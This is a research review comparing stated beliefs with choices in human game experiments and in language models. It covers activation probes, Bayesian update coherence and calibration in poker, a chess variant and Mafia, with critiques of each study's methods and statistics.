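People's choices don't perfectly match their reported beliefs, so it would be unreasonable to require this of a model. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), 28 New York University students played a two-action game with the same opponent for 60 rounds. Before each move, they wrote down the probability of each of the opponent's actions, and they earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule. If the probability that the opponent would play Green was above 0.4, the best choice was Green for one player in each pair and Red for the other.

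The students made the best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated two beliefs from the history of play. One was the average of all the opponent's past moves, and the other was that the opponent would repeat the last move. The students' choices were best responses to each of these beliefs only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The stated beliefs changed by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next, far more than the average of past moves did.

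The researchers then fitted a logit rule to the choices, using each kind of belief in turn. With stated beliefs, the estimated k was 0.57, and the rule gave the students' actual choices a typical probability of about 54%. With the average of past moves, k was 0.30 and the typical probability was just over the 50% expected from a coin flip. A poor measure of belief can make people look less responsive to payoffs than they are, which affects the beliefs a researcher infers from their choices. In the game at the start of this section, 80% play of A implies a belief of 0.78 if k is 0.57, but no belief could produce that play if k is 0.30.

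Beliefs inferred from choices were also misleading about how the students' stated beliefs depended on past moves. When Nyarko and Schotter fitted a weighting of past moves to the stated beliefs, they usually found roughly equal weight on every round. When they estimated the weighting from choices instead, the weights on earlier moves centred on zero, as if the students had considered only the latest move.

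The students' stated beliefs predicted their own moves better than their opponent's. Students earned $4.26 on average for their forecasts, but would have earned $4.43 by reporting the average of the opponent's past moves. When Nyarko and Schotter scored the forecasts by plain distance instead, the stated beliefs did better than that average. This is weak support for the stated beliefs, because plain distance rewards exaggeration and the stated beliefs were more extreme.

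Writing down a belief may have made the students act on it. Among 26 other students who played without stating beliefs, 59% of choices fitted the average of past moves, compared with 55% among those who stated them, so the questions seem to have had little effect. However, Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking could alter play in a similar repeated game, but only for players whose possible payoffs were very unequal. Some students may also have chosen a move first and then written a belief to justify it, which would raise the 75% without any belief guiding the choice.

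People are less consistent in unfamiliar games. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had each person play 14 games once, with three actions per player. In almost half of the games, people did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Noise did not account for this, since a statistical analysis that allowed for noisy decisions still rejected the hypothesis that people's actions and statements reflected the same beliefs. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions did, as if people thought harder about their opponents when predicting their moves than when choosing their own.

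Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more agreement in ten games of the same size, with participants choosing the best response to their stated beliefs 67.2% of the time. An earlier version, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, suggests some reasons. The payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds, and participants predicted how many of ten opponents would choose each action instead of giving probabilities for one opponent. The 80 participants in that version chose the best response 73% of the time. But in the two games where no action dominated another, the rates were 47.5% and 55%, compared with at least 71% in each of the other eight. Agreement may therefore have been high partly because many of the games had actions that were easy to rule out.

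### One belief or several

The experiments so far assume that each person has one belief at a time. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, suggest that people instead draw a new estimate each time they need one, from a range they find plausible. Someone may put their football team's chances of winning at 60% when they accept a bet and at 33% on the way home, without learning anything new in between.

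In the example game, suppose a player's estimate of p is 0.60 half the time and 0.35 the other half. The average is 0.475, so A is the better action, but the player will choose A only half the time. If the player draws separate estimates for the choice and the report, they will also agree only half the time, even though the player always chooses the best action for the current estimate. A researcher using the logit rule would infer a p of 0.43 from these choices, whatever the value of k.

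Wolff and Folli had 55 people choose one of four boxes, with a €7 prize for picking a different box from the one a player in an earlier experiment had picked. About 68% of choices were best responses to the beliefs people stated afterwards. Showing people more of the earlier players' choices did not raise this rate overall, which the researchers explain by saying that evidence against someone's first impression can leave them less certain. In a follow-up experiment, they asked for the same belief again after seven seconds, and people often gave a different answer. Friedman and Ward found similar variation when they asked about the same game five times without feedback. Each person's answers spanned 23 percentage points on average, and this variation was about as important as noisy choice in explaining what people did.

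The raw rates in these studies are hard to compare because random choice succeeds more often when there are fewer actions to choose from. The last column below gives each rate rescaled so that random choice is 0% and perfect consistency is 100%.

| Experiment | Actions | Best responses to stated beliefs | Random choice | Distance above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
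| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Colman and colleagues | 3 | Just over half | 33% | Just over 25% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |

The 52% comes from Wolff and Folli's survey of earlier work, which gives 59% for people in the same experiment who stated their beliefs before acting. The survey's highest rate, 89%, is from a two-action game. Colman and colleagues' result is notable because they had guided people through structured deliberation before the choice.

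### When people bet against their own reports

In those experiments, researchers compared a stated belief with a move in the game. *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?* (Andreoni and Sanchez, 2014) instead compares a stated belief with one inferred from bets. In the study, 82 students played a trust game in pairs. The first player had $10 and sent either all of it or $2 to the second player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player returned either half or a sixth of the tripled amount. In some versions, there was a known chance that the experimenters would force the first player to send the full $10.

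After everyone had chosen, the students said how likely it was that their partner had been generous, with no reward for accuracy. They then chose repeatedly between the outcome of their game and a gamble with the same two possible payoffs. The gamble's odds were stated, and changed in steps of 5 percentage points. The odds at which a student switched showed how likely they thought the better outcome was in their game.

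Second players said their partner was about 20 percentage points less likely to have sent the $10 than their bets implied. The gap was largest among the 15 students who always returned the smaller share and whom Andreoni and Sanchez classed as sophisticated. These students' bets were close to how often first players chose to send the $10 in four of the six versions, but their stated beliefs were much lower. The researchers conclude that these students knew their partners were fairly generous and said otherwise to excuse their own selfishness.

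A dislike of unknown odds can't explain the gap, because it would have made students prefer the gamble and so lowered the belief inferred from their bets. Carelessness about an unpaid question is a more plausible explanation, although the eight sophisticated students who were not consistently selfish showed only occasional gaps. A bigger problem is that the researchers classified students as sophisticated if they switched to the game's outcome almost immediately when the $10 transfer was certain. Switching early also produces a high inferred belief, so the method may have selected people whose bets would look optimistic anyway.

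## Strategies, cards and secret words: reports compared with activations and best play

Studies of people can only compare stated beliefs with choices, but when a language model's activations are open to inspection, researchers can also compare beliefs decoded from them. Sobotka and colleagues did this in repeated matrix games, Generalized Kuhn Poker and The Chameleon, using three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They conclude that the models form fairly accurate beliefs about hidden variables but report and act on them poorly. They give good evidence that the activations contain more information than the reports, but their evidence that the models fail to act on this information is weaker than the main figure suggests, because in about half of the matrix games the best move is the same whatever the model believes.

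### How the internal probes learn

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations for every token. Sobotka and colleagues take the activations from one layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses its move. If h is that list of numbers, the probe's estimate is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W and the vector b turn the list into one score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to make the probabilities match the true answers, and does not change the language model.

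The researchers collected 4,000 matrix games, 2,000 poker hands and 1,168 rounds of The Chameleon. They trained the activation probes on 65% of each set, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining 20%. The two larger models had 648 possible combinations of settings in the matrix games. The researchers tested the verbal probes on the same 20% without training them or searching for better settings.

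To test beliefs about an opponent's strategy, the researchers drew a random strategy for each player, simulated up to 30 rounds, and presented the result to the model as the history of its game. Because the model didn't choose these past moves, a model that plays badly gets the same quality of evidence as one that plays well.

### Five hidden variables

Sobotka and colleagues compared decoded and reported beliefs about five variables. They scored beliefs about strategies by total variation distance, and beliefs about the other variables by how often the top guess was correct.

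| Hidden variable | Test games | How they decode it | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy | 800 | Trained linear probe | Decoded belief |
| Equilibrium strategies | 800 | Trained linear probe | Decoded belief |
| Opponent's card | 400 | Trained linear probe | Decoded belief |
| Chameleon's identity | 230 | Trained linear probe | Decoded belief |
| Secret word | 230 | Comparison with the model's word vectors | Reported belief |

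At equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. The model can calculate the equilibrium strategies from the payoffs, and the researchers gave it no history of play, so this case tests calculation more than inference from evidence. The models' reports were worse here than a baseline that always gave the average answer from the training games. Decoded beliefs beat this kind of baseline for all five variables. For the secret word, the baseline was the most common answer instead of the average.

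The researchers could not use an ordinary trained probe for the secret word. There were 73 categories of 16 words each, or 1,168 words for 1,168 games, so each word was apparently the secret only once. A trained probe would have been tested on words it had never seen as answers. This is a more basic problem than the one the researchers give, which is that words, unlike cards, have no natural order. The players in The Chameleon have no natural order either, and an ordinary probe handled their identities well.

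For the secret words, the read-out compared the model's activations with the vector that the model uses to represent each candidate word, and converted the similarities into probabilities. Only the choice of layer depended on the true answers. The activations were taken when the chameleon was about to give a clue, so they may resemble the vector for a clue such as "textiles" more than the one for the candidate "industrial revolution". This was the only internal read-out not trained on the answers, and the only one that did worse than the reports. Given these limitations, the result doesn't show that models are unusually candid about secret words.

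### When the answer takes several steps

In another set of matrix games, the prompt said that the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers tested how well the model could tell which. They varied the number of steps needed to work out the answer:

- With one step, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, and the model had to compare these with the opponent's past moves.
- With two steps, each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, so the model had to count the two kinds of round separately.
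- With three steps, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to calculate the equilibrium strategy for each type before comparing it with the history.

Beliefs decoded from the larger models were right more than 75% of the time with one step and less than 65% with two. With three steps, accuracy fell further or levelled off, in some cases close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the models' reports declined in parallel. Sobotka and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers, and its accuracy fell in the same way.

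The drop from one step to two is good evidence of difficulty combining steps, because the extra strategies tend to make the types easier to tell apart. In the two-step example prompt, the types play A in red rounds with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.05, so a perfect reasoner could correctly name the type after a single red round about 88% of the time. With the one-step prompt's probabilities of 0.28 and 0.63, it would be right after a single round only 67.5% of the time.

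The three-step result is harder to interpret. In equilibrium, the two types in the example prompt play A with probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.70, which are hard to tell apart, so even a perfect reasoner would be right only about 72% of the time after eight rounds, compared with 85% in the one-step example. Weak evidence may therefore explain some of the low accuracy with three steps.

The models' play followed a different pattern. When the researchers supplied the payoffs in all three settings, the share of best responses fell from one step to two but rose sharply for the larger models with three steps, to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that extra information about strategies may have misdirected the models in the first two settings. A simpler explanation may be the way ties are scored. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium of such a game, both actions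 have the same expected payoff. In the example, A and B each earn 6.37 points against the first type and 6.14 against the second. If the analysis counts A as the best response in a tie, a model that tends to choose A will score very well.

### How beliefs change with each move

A model can guess the opponent's type fairly well and still react too much or too little to new evidence. Sobotka and colleagues measure this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* The coefficient compares the change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' theorem requires, both in log odds.

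Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be either type in the one-step example. The log odds of the second type are ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. If the opponent plays A, they should rise by

ln(0.63 / 0.28) = 0.81

which takes the probability of the second type from 50% to 69%. If the opponent then plays B, the log odds should change by ln(0.37 / 0.72) = −0.67, and the probability falls to 54%. The required change depends only on the latest move, so a B in round 15 should shift the log odds as much as a B in round 2.

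Suppose a model's belief goes from 50% to 60% and then to 52%. Its log odds rise by 0.41 and fall by 0.33, about half the required amount each time. The coefficient is the correlation between actual and required changes across many games, so a model that always changed its log odds by half the required amount would get a perfect score of 1. The slope of the line through the same points would be 0.5, indicating that the model reacts too weakly. Neither number measures whether the belief is accurate, since a model that starts with the wrong belief can still change it by the right amounts.

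Imran and colleagues applied the measure to models without assistant training, using everyday statements about things such as someone's favourite author. They calculated the required changes from each model's own probabilities. Across ten models from five families, the coefficients ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and the slopes from 0.30 to 0.48. Larger models generally had higher coefficients, but all of the models reacted too weakly.

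Sobotka and colleagues used the probabilities stated in the prompt for the matrix games. For poker and The Chameleon, they used the probabilities that another model gave to its own bet or clue under each possible card or role. Early in the games, decoded beliefs had much higher coefficients than reports, with a slope of about 1 for Llama in the matrix games. But the coefficient for decoded beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. The slope also fell, meaning that the beliefs changed in the right direction but by too little. The coefficient for reports declined as well.

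Part of the fall in correlation could come from the log-odds scale. Players become more certain as evidence accumulates, and near certainty, small errors in probability become large errors in log odds. An error that turns 99% into 98% changes the log odds by 0.70, about as much as a real B should in the example, while a one-point error at 50% changes them by only 0.04. Constant noise in the probabilities would therefore lower the correlation over time, even in a model that handled evidence equally well throughout.

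Random noise of this kind would not usually lower the slope, so the slope is better evidence that the decoded beliefs react too weakly late in a game. This may happen because the activations track the share of As in the history instead of the accumulated evidence. Each new move changes that share less than the one before, but it should always change the log odds by the same amount.

The activations also preserve some past moves better than others. When the researchers trained probes to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves from Llama's activations in round 15, the probes learned the first and latest moves fastest and the middle ones slowest. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early and cheating in the middle. That would work only if Llama also gave the middle rounds less weight in its decisions, and the probes' training speed doesn't show that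 it does.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a different fault in Llama 3.1 70B's reports. They compared 1,084 beliefs the model reported in two-player poker with a Bayesian calculation that took the opponent's actions into account. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the calculation gave them 66%. Its beliefs changed three to six times too much, and the changes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with those the calculation required.

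These figures are consistent with the finding that beliefs react too weakly. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the typical sizes of the changes, so the figures imply a slope of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The reports changed a lot, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and they changed too little in response to the evidence.

### From belief to move

To test whether models act on their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the decoded belief in each of 1,000 matrix games. In about 95% of games, this response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own move probabilities. Best responses to the beliefs the models reported also did better than the models' own play.

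The 95% figure is a poor measure of how badly the models play. Suppose A is worth 2 points more than B and the model plays A with a probability of 99%. Always playing A earns 0.02 points more on average, so the game counts as an improvement. A language model almost always gives each action some probability, so the best response to the decoded belief wins the comparison whenever it is actually the better action. A model that played almost perfectly would produce the same 95% as one that played at random. The researchers also generated moves at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes its most likely action, so a 1% chance of playing B would never lose it any points in actual play.

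Picking the better action doesn't always require a belief either. Sobotka and colleagues draw all payoffs at random between 0 and 10 and mention no step that removes games with a dominant action, so about half of their games should have one. In those games, the dominant action is the best response to any belief, however inaccurate, so always playing the best response does better than a model that gives the worse action some probability.

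In the other half, a player could ignore the history and treat the opponent's two actions as equally likely. If the opponent's strategy and all the payoffs come from uniform distributions, this rule picks the better action with probability 2 ln 2 − 2/3, or about 72%. Over all the games, the rule would therefore beat the models' play about 86% of the time.

If the decoded beliefs lead to the better action in 95% of all games, they do so in about 90% of the games where belief matters, compared with 72% for the rule. They clearly contain useful information about the opponent. But part of the measured belief-action gap has nothing to do with beliefs, because a model that gives weight to a dominated action has failed to compare the payoffs. The average number of points lost in games without a dominant action would be more informative.

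Llama lost some points because it was biased towards the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was the best response, its probability was lower and varied widely. The bias towards A remained when B was listed first, although the researchers had initially described it as a preference for the first option. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt made the choices more balanced.

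The researchers also added decoded beliefs to the prompt to see whether this would improve play in general. The added beliefs changed the models' move probabilities considerably in all three games but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

### Changing the belief inside the model

A more direct test is to alter the activations and see whether the move changes. The weights of a trained probe define a direction along which a decoded belief increases, such as the belief that the opponent holds a higher card. Sobotka and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations while it chose its move. They checked whether the move probabilities came closer to those the model gave when the opponent actually had a higher card. A random change would bring them closer about half the time.

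Steering succeeded in around 70% of trials in the matrix games, but only about as often as chance for gpt-oss in poker. The researchers conclude that decoded beliefs have a weak causal influence on moves.

Dominant actions may make the influence look weaker than it is. When a game has one, the best move is the same whatever the player believes, so steering has no correct change of move to produce. Half of the matrix games are like this. If steering worked only at chance level in those games, a 70% success rate overall would mean 90% in the other half. The true figure is probably below 90%, because the models are not ideal players. Repeating the analysis on games without dominated actions would show how much difference this makes.

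Steering could also fail because the model uses a different representation to choose its move. A probe finds a direction that predicts the answer, but the rest of the network may respond mainly to other directions that carry similar information. Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would still be a belief-action gap. Every later component starts by applying a linear operation to the activations, so it could also extract any information that a linear probe recovers. If the model doesn't fully use that information, it has failed to turn what was available into good moves.

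The reply is reasonable if the gap means only that a better player could have used the same activations to earn more. But it makes the gap partly a matter of definition, because any useful information that a probe can find and the model doesn't use then counts as a belief the model failed to act on. Later components could read that information, but training may not have taught them to.

In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next move became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. This order is consistent with the model using the opponent's type to choose its move. The type generally remained decodable in the late layers, so the network does not appear to discard it before that choice. The researchers say this evidence is only correlational.

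### Closed models and models that reason

Companies don't give outside researchers access to the activations of closed models, so Sobotka and colleagues could compare only reports and moves in GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning first, and the accuracy of its reports was about the same as the best open model's or slightly better. The other two models reasoned first and did much better.

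Reasoning also changed the effect of adding steps. Like the open models, GPT-5.4 mini became less accurate with more steps, while GPT-5 and Claude did better with two steps than with one. This supports the view that the two-step games contain more evidence and that the other models fail to combine it. The reasoning models' belief changes still became less coherent over the rounds, but more slowly.

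GPT-5.4 mini also had a letter preference, but for B instead of A. The letter preference mostly disappeared in the reasoning models. Claude's written reasoning often included an estimate of the opponent's strategy, which may have helped in the same way as adding a decoded belief to the prompt.

For GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers also calculated the best response to the model's reported beliefs in 300 games with two actions and 300 with three. This response would have earned more than the model's actual policy in 8.5% of the two-action games and 28.1% of the three-action games. The researchers interpret the increase as a sign that the gap between belief and action reopens in more complex games.

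Dominant actions again account for part of the increase. When all payoffs are random, the chance that a player has one action that is best against everything the opponent might do is one in two with two actions each, but one in nine with three. If GPT-5.4 mini always played the dominant action when there was one, its failure rate in the remaining games, where belief matters, would be 17% with two actions and 32% with three. That rate nearly doubles, while the rate across all games more than triples. Three actions also give the model more ways to choose badly.

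The 8.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and the 95% for the open models may not be comparable either. If the calculation for GPT-5.4 mini used only its chosen move, a game in which that move was already the best response would count as no improvement. The same game would count as an improvement for an open model that gave that move a probability of 99%.

### Whether the models know more than they report

Sobotka and colleagues describe the decoded beliefs as accurate ones that the models fail to put into words. But only the probes were trained on correct answers, and that alone could make them more accurate than the models' reports.

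A trained probe can be more accurate than the model's own report because the request for the "most likely" strategy is ambiguous. After the opponent has played A once, a model that takes the request literally will report that the opponent always plays A, with an average total variation distance from the truth of 0.33. A probe can learn that opponents' strategies vary widely and give A a probability of two-thirds, which lowers the average error to 0.20. The probe has learned how the researchers generate opponents, and the model may have had exactly the same evidence in its activations. The probe's advantage shrinks as the history gets longer.

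A probe can learn even more in poker, because the opponents are language models with their own betting habits. Over 1,300 training hands, it can learn that a bet of 50 usually means a high card, even if the model being probed has learned nothing about how its opponents bet. The activations then need only contain a record of the bets, from which the probe can infer the card.

Sobotka and colleagues reply with two tests. In the first, they trained a linear predictor on the raw facts of the matrix games, such as past moves and payoffs, instead of Llama's activations. This predictor identified the opponent's strategy nearly as accurately as the internal probe did, so the probe's accuracy on strategy is little evidence that the model formed its own beliefs about it. But the predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, where the internal probe did much better.

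This shows that the network transforms the raw facts into something more useful, because a linear predictor can't calculate an equilibrium from payoffs. It doesn't show that the model has formed a belief it could report about the type, because a network can combine its inputs in many ways and a trained probe can pick out whichever combinations predict the answer. The test also covered only the matrix games, although the worry about learned habits is strongest in poker.

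The second test measures how quickly a probe learns. The researchers imagine sending the true answers to someone who already has the activations. They send a first batch of answers in full, train a probe on it, use the probe's predictions to shorten the next batch, and repeat. With two equally likely types, each answer takes one bit to send without the probe's predictions. If the probe needs many examples to predict well, the early batches still take many bits and the total stays high.

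Using Llama's activations reduced the number of bits needed per answer by a factor of 1.85, to about 0.54. The factor was 1.82 for Qwen and only 1.20 for gpt-oss. For the two larger models, this makes it unlikely that the probe is computing most of the answer itself. But the test covers only the one-step type question, and it still puts the verbal report at a disadvantage.

A small model trained only on poker illustrates the same difficulty. *Emergent World Beliefs* trained a GPT-2-style model with 87 million parameters on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a small neural network reached about 98%. The network's estimates of the player's chance of winning correlated with simulated values at 0.59. But both results were strongest in the earliest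 layers, where the model has done little computation, so the probes may have calculated much of the answer from the visible cards. The model also can't answer questions in words, so there is no report to compare with its activations.

A fairer comparison would also allow some correction of the model's report. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tried this with logic problems. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument that were not in its training data, scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

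Much of this apparently hidden knowledge was present in the model's output. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" favoured "yes" more strongly for the valid conclusion in 89% of pairs, but the model was so biased towards "yes" that "no" never scored higher. Subtracting one constant from the difference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did four worked examples in the prompt. The probe's advantage over the output scores fell from 7.6 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.8 at 8 billion.

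A similar preference could affect reports in games. If a model tends to name player 2 as the chameleon, its top guess will often be wrong, even if the probability it gives player 3 rises whenever player 3 is the chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues could check for this by fitting one constant per player on their training games and then scoring the corrected reports.

Such a correction may not remove the whole gap. When Villuri and colleagues asked a model about the final position after two or three moves on a grid, the probe ranked true positions above false ones 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the output scores. With longer paths, neither was much better than chance, which suggests that the model had not worked out the position.

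In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for hidden knowledge. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who manufactured a particular vehicle. For each question they collected up to 1,000 different answers and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Adding a constant to every answer's score would not change the ranking, so a general preference for "yes" can't explain poor performance. A trained probe still beat the best method based on output probabilities by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

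On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. But these probes also learned from correct answers, so they may have picked up visible differences between right and wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own conclusions to logic problems, ten simple features of the written answer, including length and format, could match or beat probes on the activations. They did not run that check on the factual questions.

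In every comparison that Gekhman and colleagues ran, the best output-based method was to show the model a candidate answer and measure the probability that it would call the answer true. This worked better than measuring the probability that the model would produce the answer itself. Researchers could apply this method to poker by asking separately about each of the 19 cards an opponent might hold, then correcting the resulting probabilities using the same hands that train the internal probe. If the belief decoded by the probe were still more accurate than the corrected answers, the probe's training would no longer be an obvious explanation for the difference.

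## Reports taken during live games, set against captures and votes

In a live game, unlike in Sobotka and colleagues' simulated matrix games, a model has to update its belief over many turns, and it often has reasons to act that are unrelated to the hidden variable. Two projects, one using a chess variant and the other Mafia, question models throughout the game and compare the answers with the models' next actions.

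### Confident captures in a chess variant

In Joshi's chess variant, a player wins by capturing the opponent's regent, the piece with royal status. The king starts as the regent, but players can secretly transfer the status to another piece from their fourth turn, and again after 15 more moves. The models played against a program that follows fixed rules and does not try to guess what they believe. With each move, they listed the squares where the opponent's regent might be. The software logged every transfer, so Joshi could check these lists against the regent's actual position.

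The main result is that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the regent, and only one of them was. If those probabilities had been calibrated, at least half of the captures would have won the game. The model was right in 0 of 22 captures in a first batch of games and 1 of 40 in a second batch that Joshi ran to check the first. The other models did better, but they made very few such captures.

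| Model | Correct captures at 50% confidence or more | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shorter output limit | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

Only the first three intervals lie entirely below 50%, so only those rows are clear evidence of overconfidence. Joshi warns against reading the table as a ranking by ability. Giving Gemini 3 Flash more room to write raised its rate by 11 percentage points, close to the 15 points that separate it from GPT-5 mini, and either difference could be due to chance.

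Captures are also a biased sample of the model's beliefs, because players tend to capture exposed pieces, which are less likely than others to be the regent. The Brier scores suggest how strong this bias is. On captures, Flash-Lite scored 0.1445, while a guesser who gave every remaining piece the same probability would have scored 0.0203. A score that low is possible only if at most about 2% of the captured pieces were regents. Flash-Lite was therefore right about as rarely when confident as on captures in general.

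This bias explains the low success rate but doesn't justify the model's confidence, which should have allowed for the bias because the model could see which pieces were exposed. Joshi also scored the model's beliefs on every turn after the opening moves, a measure that doesn't depend on what the model captured. They were worse than equal guessing by 0.06 in one batch and 0.07 in the other.

It may have been impossible to do much better than giving every piece the same probability. None of the methods Joshi tried reliably beat that once transfers were possible, including a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The position gives good clues about which piece will receive the royal status (three guesses included it 83.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a simple baseline), but the opponent transfers it at nearly random moments. Flash-Lite's failure to find the regent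 is therefore understandable, but its confidence was too high. With twelve pieces left and no useful evidence, a sensible player would give each about an 8% chance of being the regent, and would never make a capture at 50% confidence.

The problem may not be specific to hidden information either. ConfidenceBench, a benchmark of stated confidence that Joshi cites, ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas 99.3% of Flash-Lite's excess error on captures in the first batch came from the high-confidence ones. This is a weak reply, because the Brier score squares errors. A wrong answer at 80% scores 0.64 and one at 10% scores 0.01, so a few confident mistakes will account for nearly all of the error whatever caused them.

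Joshi also checked whether the model's beliefs were related to its captures. In 91 captures, the model had named at least two possible squares for the regent. It captured a piece on one of the named squares in 24 of them (26.4%), about the same as the 29.2% that Joshi estimated for captures unrelated to the squares it named.

The list apparently didn't guide the captures, but this isn't necessarily inconsistent. Taking an undefended queen is usually a good move even if the queen is almost certainly not the regent. In one game, Flash-Lite put 70% and 20% on two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the regent. A more direct test would count the turns on which a model could have captured a piece it gave a 70% chance of being the regent but did something else. By the model's own estimate, that capture would probably have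 won the game.

### Questions after every message in Mafia

The hidden roles in Mafia stay fixed, and the players' conversation provides evidence about them. Karpov and colleagues question copies of the surviving players. Each copy gives the role it thinks each other player has, with a confidence from 0 to 100, or answers "Unknown". It also ranks the others by suspicion and predicts who suspects it. Mafia members already know their partners, so the accuracy figures cover only players on the villagers' side.

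An earlier version of the paper, from July 2026, reports 32 games between copies of a DeepSeek model. The villagers' side began with almost no opinions and became more accurate in the longer games.

| Round | "Unknown" answers | Mafia members identified | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9% | 5.4% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 60.9% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 93.5% | 29.3% |

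The third column counts "Unknown" as a miss, which is why the early figures are below chance. The later figures probably exaggerate how much the models learned from the discussion, because eliminations reveal roles and leave fewer candidates, and the players could see their own earlier answers. The last row covers only 77 judgements. The mafia won 31 of the 32 games, and the number of judgements fell from 2,539 in round 1 to 304 in round 2, so most games seem to have ended before the villagers' side had worked out much about who the mafia were. In 100 games with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the share of mafia members identified levelled off at 21–29% and was never above chance.

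The models' confidence only weakly predicted whether their guesses were right. DeepSeek's role guesses were right 46% of the time at a confidence of 20–39, 43% at 40–59, 46% at 60–79 and 55% at 80–99. In a separate batch of 30 games, guesses with a confidence of 80 or more averaged 89.6% confidence, but 61.4% of them were right.

These scores are meaningful because the game software records everyone's role. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) also collected suspicion ratings after every statement in games of Werewolf, but compared them with the speaker's own account of whether the statement was deceptive. Villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive and werewolves called 76% of theirs deceptive, so an observer who could perfectly tell the two sides apart would still score poorly.

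Some of the changes in a player's suspicions are random. In the July version of the Mafia paper, Karpov and colleagues asked the model the same question five times at each of 40 saved states. Its top suspect differed in 34.8% of pairs of answers from the same state (confidence interval 24–47%), which confirms the figure Joshi cites. The later version reports 46.7%, but from only nine saved states, so the two figures are compatible.

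During play, the top suspect changed 48.7% of the time from one question to the next. About 70% of these changes could be random variation rather than a response to what someone had said. The rate of random change was 65% in round 0, when the players had little information, and 21% in round 1.

### How an accusation changes a belief

If a third of answers change for no reason, the effect of a single message is hard to measure by asking the same question before and after it. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by showing the model its first answer when asking again. The researchers generated 200 seven-player games of Werewolf between open models and had Claude Opus 4.6 find 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Two of the researchers labelled 150 of the messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

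They then gave a model everything a surviving village-side player had seen before one of these messages. The model rated both the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). Next it read the message, along with its own two ratings, and stated how far the message had moved each rating, again from −3 to +3.

Asking both before and after the message separates suspicion it caused from suspicion the player already had. Asking beforehand also records how much the observer trusted the accuser, so the researchers can test whether trust affects the response. But the shift is how much the model reports changing its mind, not the difference between two independent ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the first rating may anchor the model. They chose this method because a model asked again without seeing that rating might reassess the whole game.

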